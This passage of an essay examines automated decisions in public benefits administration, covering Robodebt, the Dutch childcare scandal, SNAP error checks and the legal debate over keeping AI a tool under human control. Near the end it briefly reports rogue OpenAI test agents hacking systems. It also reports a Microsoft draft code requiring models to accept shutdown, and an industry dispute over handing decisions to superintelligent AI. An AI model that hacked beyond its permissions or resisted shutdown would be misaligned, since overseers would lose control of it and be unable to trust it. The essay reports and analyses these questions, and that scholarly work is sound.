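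The office could also give the reviewer fewer and better questions. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates checks that experienced staff make before a state pays out a benefit. American states have a strong reason to want such checks, because from October 2027 those with error rates of 6% or more must pay part of the benefits themselves. A statistical model can rank the files by risk, but the reviewer still has to search each one. A language model could point to a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. In the simulation, using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with such flags.

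Nobody has yet run this system, and the result depends on assumptions, such as that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the documents and that 80% of its flags are correct. The main assumptions also allow for reviewers missing errors but not for reviewers introducing them, and the caseworker experiment suggests this is optimistic. No model can flag wages from a job that the applicant never mentioned. Still, checking a payslip against a form would have helped Ana.

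These proposals address Green's complaint that reviewers perform badly. They help less when the rule reviewers apply is itself wrong, and cases from two governments show how much damage such a rule can do.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, the Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts, used no AI. Unemployment benefit and similar payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office knew how much employers had paid people over a year. From 2015, and on a large scale from 2016, the welfare agency compared these yearly figures with the fortnightly income recipients had reported. If the two didn't seem to match, it asked the recipient to explain. If she didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips from several years earlier, the program spread her yearly income evenly over the period.

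Suppose Mia earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the next 13. She truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but the program averaged her A$26,000 in earnings over all 26 fortnights, which gave her an income of A$1,000 in each. Under a simplified rule that pays A$500 a fortnight and deducts half of any income above A$100, she would seem entitled to only A$50. The agency would demand A$450 back for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$5,850 in total, even though she owed nothing.

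Averaging gives the right figure for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. The earnings of people who need benefits for part of the year usually vary, so the method failed for the group it was meant to check.

Officials had sometimes used averaging before, but they generally contacted employers first and handled about 20,000 cases a year. The automated system could send that many notices in a week, and it left recipients to find the evidence. In 2021 the Federal Court recorded that the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people with no proper legal basis, and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government repaid the money and settled a class action for A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

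The royal commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law didn't allow debts based on averaging in this way, but the 2015 proposal to cabinet left this out. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

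People did check the program. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw what it was doing and warned senior managers in early 2017. From March that year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average didn't prove a debt. The agency didn't appeal against his decisions or apply them to anyone else, and because the tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, other recipients couldn't cite them. Carney corrected the error in each case that reached him, but the program kept making it in others. The government stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court.

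A human reviewer at the agency would have helped Mia if the reviewer had been free to phone the employer, as officers used to. A reviewer told to treat the average as proof would have confirmed the debt.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and staff manually reviewed those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff got no information about why the model had selected an application.

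An officer in that position can't tell whether the model reacted to a missing invoice or to a foreign passport, so she can't discount a bad reason. She also has a motive to keep looking until she finds an irregularity, and she usually could find one because the benefit has so many conditions. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had processed applicants' nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way, and later fined it €2.75 million.

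The model only chose files, however. Families were ruined mostly by the way officials and judges read the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. If a mother received €10,000 in benefit for a year and should have paid €1,000 herself, but could prove only €900 of it, a proportional reduction would have required her to repay €1,000. The tax authority instead demanded all €10,000, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

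Many victims never received a high score from the model. A special team investigated whole childcare agencies, and in 2014 it stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used one agency in Eindhoven before establishing that any of them had done anything wrong. Officials also accused parents of intent or gross negligence, often with little individual evidence, and refused them payment plans. In 2017 an internal legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote a memo saying that the authority had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents, but her superiors ignored it.

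A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and it blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the next month. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

If the authority had picked files at random, the selection would not have discriminated, but the selected parents would still have faced the same demands. Most of the financial harm therefore came from human choices, while the model helped determine which parents suffered it. The model's role still mattered because it made foreign nationality a reason for suspicion, which a proper review of the system before use should have caught.

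The case also shows a weakness in measuring review by its error rate. An officer who found the missing €100 and demanded €10,000 had correctly detected an error under the legal standard of the time, so an audit would have counted her as a good reviewer.

### Free lunches without a form

Data matching can work well. American schools serve free lunches to children from poor households, and parents traditionally had to apply by reporting their income and household size. Under a 2004 law, states compare the list of households on SNAP with the lists of pupils, and a child who appears on both gets free meals without an application. Studies for the Department of Agriculture have found fewer eligibility mistakes among these children than among those whose parents applied, partly because parents often report their income wrongly.

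The match sometimes fails, for example when SNAP records list a girl as Catherine and school records list her as Katie. The program can't refuse anyone, so her parents can still fill out the form like everyone else. If it matches a child wrongly, the government pays for some extra lunches. The program also repeats any mistake a SNAP caseworker has made. With an error rate around 10%, this will happen fairly often, but no family is billed for it years later.

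Robodebt also matched one agency's records against another's. The tax records it used could show Mia's earnings for a year but not for a particular fortnight, and the amount of her benefit depended on her fortnightly earnings. By contrast, a child's right to free lunches depends on whether her household receives SNAP, which the SNAP list records.

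## Whether AI should remain a collaborative tool

Many lawyers, officials and AI companies hold that AI should remain a tool that people work with. The first of the "new laws of robotics" that the American law professor Frank Pasquale proposed in 2020 is that AI should complement professionals, not replace them. Supporters of keeping an officer to review a program's decisions need a reason besides accuracy, because she can add more mistakes than she removes. They may also want different things from Pasquale's principle, so they can disagree about whether a program may refuse someone's rent claim.

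### Three versions of the claim

One version of the view that AI should remain a collaborative tool requires a person to decide every case. Software may collect a claimant's payslips, calculate a score and draft a letter, but a person must weigh the claim before the office acts on it. Italy's Law 132 comes close to requiring this for AI systems in public offices.

The override version of collaboration lets a program decide as long as a person can stop or change the result. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires roughly this.

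The aims version requires only that people choose the system's purpose, which cases it handles and what it may never do, and that they can withdraw it. Nobody has to review Ana's claim, but someone with public authority must already have decided what counts as income and whether the program may refuse people with back pay.

An office can meet the strictest of these three versions of the rule and still fail the loosest. Suppose an inspector personally decides every claim that the error score flags, but the supplier chose the model's criteria and nobody in the office knows what they are. A person decides each case, but no public body has set the aims. Conversely, a parliament could debate every weight in a program that then decides 100,000 claims on its own. An argument for one version may therefore not support another.

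### From "human-in-command" to the AI Act

The phrase "human-in-command" entered EU debate through the opinion on AI that the European Economic and Social Committee adopted in May 2017. Catelijne Muller, who drafted it, wanted "machines remain machines" to be the starting point, with people in control at all times. She wanted people to be able to do more than stop a machine. According to the EESC, she thought they should also decide if, when and how to use AI, which tasks to transfer to it, and whether they want it to make medical decisions at all. This gives people control over the aims of AI use but not necessarily over every decision, since they may choose to let a machine decide.

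Muller also suggested that the answer should depend on the risk, Agence Europe reported. If the risk is high, a person should decide, possibly with a machine's help. Otherwise the machine may decide, provided that a person can explain the reasons for the decision. Ana's income test would easily meet that condition, but her error score might not.

In April 2019 the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which made human agency and oversight the first of seven requirements. The group thought that the ability to intervene in every decision cycle was in many cases neither possible nor desirable. It described human-in-command as the ability to oversee a system's whole activity, including its effects on society, and to decide whether and when to use it. The less oversight people can exercise, the group said, the more testing and the stricter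 governance a system needs. This treats testing as a partial substitute for supervision, which concedes a good deal to people who care more about a program's reliability than about human supervision.

The European Economic and Social Committee adopted *Human-centric artificial intelligence* in October 2019 by 198 votes to one, with four abstentions. The opinion calls AI a tool and not an end in itself, and insists that people keep "the freedom to decide differently from the AI system". The Committee also doubted that oversight would be enough to establish who is responsible, and wanted separate rules assigning responsibility to people or legal entities.

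The Commission's February 2020 white paper on AI included several forms of human oversight. It suggested that only a person might reject an application for social security benefits, whereas software could reject a credit card application if a person could review the decision afterwards. A driverless car might have a stop button or a built-in rule against driving in fog. Under that scheme, an officer would have decided Ana's case. The AI Act, adopted four years later, dropped the idea that only a person may refuse a benefit. Its sixth recital still describes AI as a technology that should "serve as a tool for people", but this concerns whom AI should benefit and does not settle who decides.

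### The reservation of humanity

Italian and Spanish lawyers have the most developed argument for the case-by-case version. Gallone defines the reservation of humanity as a legal sphere that belongs only to humans and that the law may not shrink. Within it, a machine can only be a tool that supports people. His argument draws on the Italian Constitution's provisions on officials and dignity, and Article 28, on responsibility, can supplement it.

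Article 97 and the articles that follow describe a public administration organized into offices, whose officials have their own powers and responsibilities and normally win their posts by competition. Gallone sees such an administration as made by people and for people. Article 28 makes officials directly liable, under criminal, civil and administrative law, for acts that violate rights, and extends civil liability to the state. If no official decides Ana's claim, it is harder to say who would be personally liable under the article. Article 2 protects the inviolable rights of the person. Gallone reads it as ruling out any equal ranking of human beings and machines, and therefore requiring a human choice to keep the two in their proper order. He quotes the constitutional lawyer Erik Longo, who fears that letting a machine decide about people treats them as objects.

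The provisions on officials prove little, as do the rules on appointing judges, because only humans could do these jobs in 1947. The argument from Article 28 is better, but a person can be made responsible earlier in the process. Finnish Customs names the person who approves each automated procedure, and a court could hold such a person responsible for a program that ignores arrears.

The argument from dignity is the hardest to dismiss and the hardest to apply. A program that grants a claim in one minute treats the claimant as a row of numbers, but few claimants would feel degraded by it. An officer who confirms a refusal without reading it shows Ana little more respect than the program did. Perhaps dignity requires that she can put her case to somebody who can change the result, but the override version would also give her that.

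Gallone himself relies on the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who thinks people should keep the power to "decide to decide". Floridi would let people give up a decision when reasons such as effectiveness outweigh the loss of control, as long as they can take it back. This principle of careful delegation fits the aims version much better than it fits a permanent ban.

In experiments that Benjamin Minhao Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia published in 2022, participants rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave decisions that people could understand. The gap came more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether the judge had understood the litigant. Part of what people call respect may therefore be an expectation of good work, which can change.

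Juli Ponce Solé, an administrative lawyer in Barcelona, defends a narrower reservation. He would let software make bound decisions but only support discretionary ones. Good administration obliges an authority to weigh the relevant facts and interests with due care. He thinks this takes empathy and the ability to infer the most likely explanation from incomplete clues, which machines lack. An officer who sees late wages, a new address and a missed rent payment might guess that Ana's employer is failing and ask about it.

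With this version, an office can work out which decisions need a person and why, but it depends on what machines can't do. In a 2023 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, health professionals compared answers to 195 patients' questions without knowing who had written them. They rated 45% of a chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, against 5% of the doctors'. The chatbot presumably felt nothing, but Ana receives only a letter from her caseworker, not the caseworker's feelings.

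A defender of human decision-making can answer that its value lies in the position officials share with the people they judge, not in their skill at sounding kind. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgement in turn. An officer who decides rent support claims might lose her own job one day and need that support, but a program never will. Better software would not weaken this argument. The argument applies less well to some decisions, though, because an officer who decides asylum claims is normally a citizen and will never have to make one.

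### Accountability, legitimacy and new cases

Someone must answer for a refusal, and a machine can't, which is one reason most lawyers rejected electronic personality. That doesn't mean an officer has to decide each claim. Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact. An inspector with three minutes per file is in that position. It would be fairer to hold responsible whoever bought the score, approved the threshold and could have suspended both, and an office can do that under any of the three versions.

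Democratic legitimacy concerns who is entitled to decide, however good the decision is. The political philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge. A model that predicted tenants' hardship better than every officer still wouldn't be entitled to define hardship. Critics can reply that nobody elected the officers either. On this view, officers' decisions are legitimate because they apply rules that an elected parliament made and can change, and a program can apply the same rules. I think this reply answers the legitimacy objection to programs deciding individual cases, but not the objection to programs setting the aims.

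The last argument in this group concerns cases that nobody foresaw. Micklitz, Pollicino and colleagues (2021), in *Regulation and Policy*, trace it from Roscoe Pound, who attacked "mechanical jurisprudence" more than a century ago, to H. L. A. Hart, who held that legislators have typical cases in mind and that other cases require a fresh choice. They add that even in social security, where detailed rules leave little discretion, removing all of it can defeat the purpose of the scheme. A rent statute that excludes tenants because their employers paid them late is one example.

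However, Pound and Hart were writing about people who apply written rules. Micklitz and colleagues themselves ask whether such tasks are beyond any algorithm, or whether people just can't perform them by following instructions. A learned model doesn't need a written instruction for every situation, so the old criticism applies more strongly to the crude income test than to a language model. But a learned model still raises the question of authority that also arises with judges. If it began to count back pay differently, perhaps for good reasons, it would change the rule for every tenant without approval from a minister or a court.

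### Consistency, speed and bias

Opponents of keeping AI as a tool point to how inconsistent human decisions are. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum cases, found that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one immigration judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. They argue that a single program would at least treat these applicants alike. The best reply is that an office can get some of this consistency from decision support, for example by using a program to identify officers whose refusal rates are far from their colleagues'. A program that decides alone will also repeat its mistakes in similar cases.

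An office that spends 24 minutes on each of 9,000 claims a month needs 3,600 hours of work, or 24 officers working 150 hours each. If it has only three officers, and a law requires a person to decide every claim without funding the other 21, either claims will pile up or officers will sign decisions without properly reviewing them. Defenders of human decisions can respond by letting a program grant claims and having officers decide possible refusals, as Finnish Customs does, but they then give up human decisions for most claimants.

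Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions with New York data in 2018. They estimated that an algorithm could have jailed about 40% fewer defendants with no increase in missed court dates, while also reducing racial disparities. Software can also spread discrimination, as the Commission's hiring and lending experiment showed. As with machine judges, the practical advantage is that an office can test a program before using it, but this helps only if someone runs the test.

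### A right to a well-calibrated decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor in Chicago, considered four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment by the state, and harm to third parties. He found that none justifies a general right to a human decision. Human officials also generalise, and they often give poor reasons or none. He instead proposed a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a machine whose design would address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination.

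The proposal would appeal to someone like Ana. An officer reviewing her file may correct one refusal, but a court that found the program badly designed could order the office to correct the error for every tenant and give them back pay.

But calibration, in its ordinary statistical sense, leaves an important choice open. Suppose the office's model gives every claim either 0.80 or 0.10, flags the higher score, and is perfectly calibrated for tenants with irregular and regular pay alike, so that 80% of the flagged claims in each group contain an error:

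| | Irregular pay | Regular pay |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged at 0.80 | 300 | 50 |
| Flagged claims with an error | 240 | 40 |
| All claims without an error | 690 | 865 |
| Flagged claims without an error | 60 (8.7%) | 10 (1.2%) |

A tenant who has made no mistake is more than seven times as likely to face an inspector if her pay is irregular. The office could even out these rates by using different thresholds, but it would then treat tenants with the same risk differently. When the underlying error rates differ, no imperfect score can satisfy both ideas of fairness. A more accurate model can reduce the conflict, but someone still has to choose between them. Huq's right therefore depends on the aims version.

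It is also hard for one person to use. Ana can tell whether an officer has spoken to her, but she can't tell from a single refusal how the program treats thousands of other people. To find that out, she would need an auditor, a campaign group or a court with access to the records.

### What greater accuracy changes

AI systems can already do much of what people making the older arguments assumed only humans could do. In November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a breakthrough by the AI company Anthropic on a "Holy Grail" mathematics problem. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) reported that AI systems had also found critical security flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure. A current model can read a payslip, identify the word "arrears", find the hardship clause and write to Ana about it. The objection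 that software would never ask her therefore applies only to older software.

As AI becomes more accurate, it weakens every argument for keeping a person involved to improve the answers, whether by catching mistakes, inferring facts from scattered clues or noticing unusual cases. These arguments weaken most for bound decisions, where an expert can usually establish the right answer. There is no such answer to whether a sick child and a rent of 48% of income amount to "exceptional hardship". A model that agrees with past officers 95% of the time predicts their decisions accurately, but those decisions may differ from what parliament wanted.

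Making AI more accurate doesn't weaken the arguments from legitimacy and accountability, because they don't depend on AI making mistakes. It also doesn't weaken the concern about who may change a rule for everyone at once.

People get worse at overriding automated systems as those systems improve. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains that operators who rarely have to act lose the skill they need when something goes wrong. If a program errs once in 1,000 decisions and an officer checks 20 a day, she will see a mistake about once every 50 working days and may well miss it. Yet more capable systems can do more damage when they go wrong. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) mentions hacking by hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents in July. An office could reasonably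 stop asking officers to confirm individual payments and still want several people who know how to shut the system down.

### Microsoft's code and the Pope's address

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The trade magazine THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

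In a benefits office, a model that followed this code would leave a claim undecided if it lacked permission to open the register, and wouldn't try to get access another way. That supports the override version. But the code governs how a model behaves, not which jobs its customers give it, so a model that followed it could still refuse Ana's claim without anyone monitoring the decision.

At a meeting of the Pontifical Academy for Life on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV called machines instruments, not persons, and warned that giving them legal personality could leave people who suffer harm facing a faceless entity (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026). He also said that certain decisions must never be delegated. His explanation sets a weaker requirement, that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force remain under effective, informed and responsible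 human control. A person who can only override a machine's decisions might satisfy that requirement.

The Pope's examples included lists of suspects and border databases, where a person risks becoming mere data. He didn't list rent support, though a tenant who might lose her home could see the same risk there. He considered the lack of institutions perhaps the most urgent problem, because many of the ethical principles are already known. He asked for shared standards, independent supervision and clear ways to examine and challenge decisions about how AI is developed and used. These requests are closer to the aims version than to a demand for more caseworkers.

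### The November dispute

On 25 November Mills reported that a common view inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was that people should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show the cars are safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken publicly against a handover, without naming Anthropic.

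Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei opposes handing governance to AI but has mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He would accept limits where automation destroys jobs too fast or lets AI build its successors with too little supervision. He accused rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" while building much the same products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Suleyman agreed with Amodei about the slogans. The news site Axios stood by its report. Castro (2026) suggests in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the executives may be closer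 in practice than they sound. Altman, for instance, has also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful for cars and drugs, where people largely agree on what success means and can measure it. It is much less clear in public administration. Deciding Ana's claim is a task, but it is also an exercise of state power over her. A program that decides 9,000 such claims a month determines, in practice, how the state treats its poorer tenants, even if nobody chose to let AI govern. Distinguishing governing from completing a task in an office would require asking who set the rules, who can change them and whether a claimant can reach that person.

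Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a similar drift in the lecture that The Harvard Crimson covered. He thinks much of the industry expects AI to take growing control of governments and companies because people see this as inevitable, not because they think it is good. He urged his audience to reject the assumption that it is inevitable.

The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) raises a different objection to Amodei's position in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, arguing that a company can't claim to support democratic control of AI while building machines to replace people, because nobody voted for that. Voters seldom approve a technology directly, but parliaments can vote on whether a program may exercise public power, and Australia's parliament decides this statute by statute.
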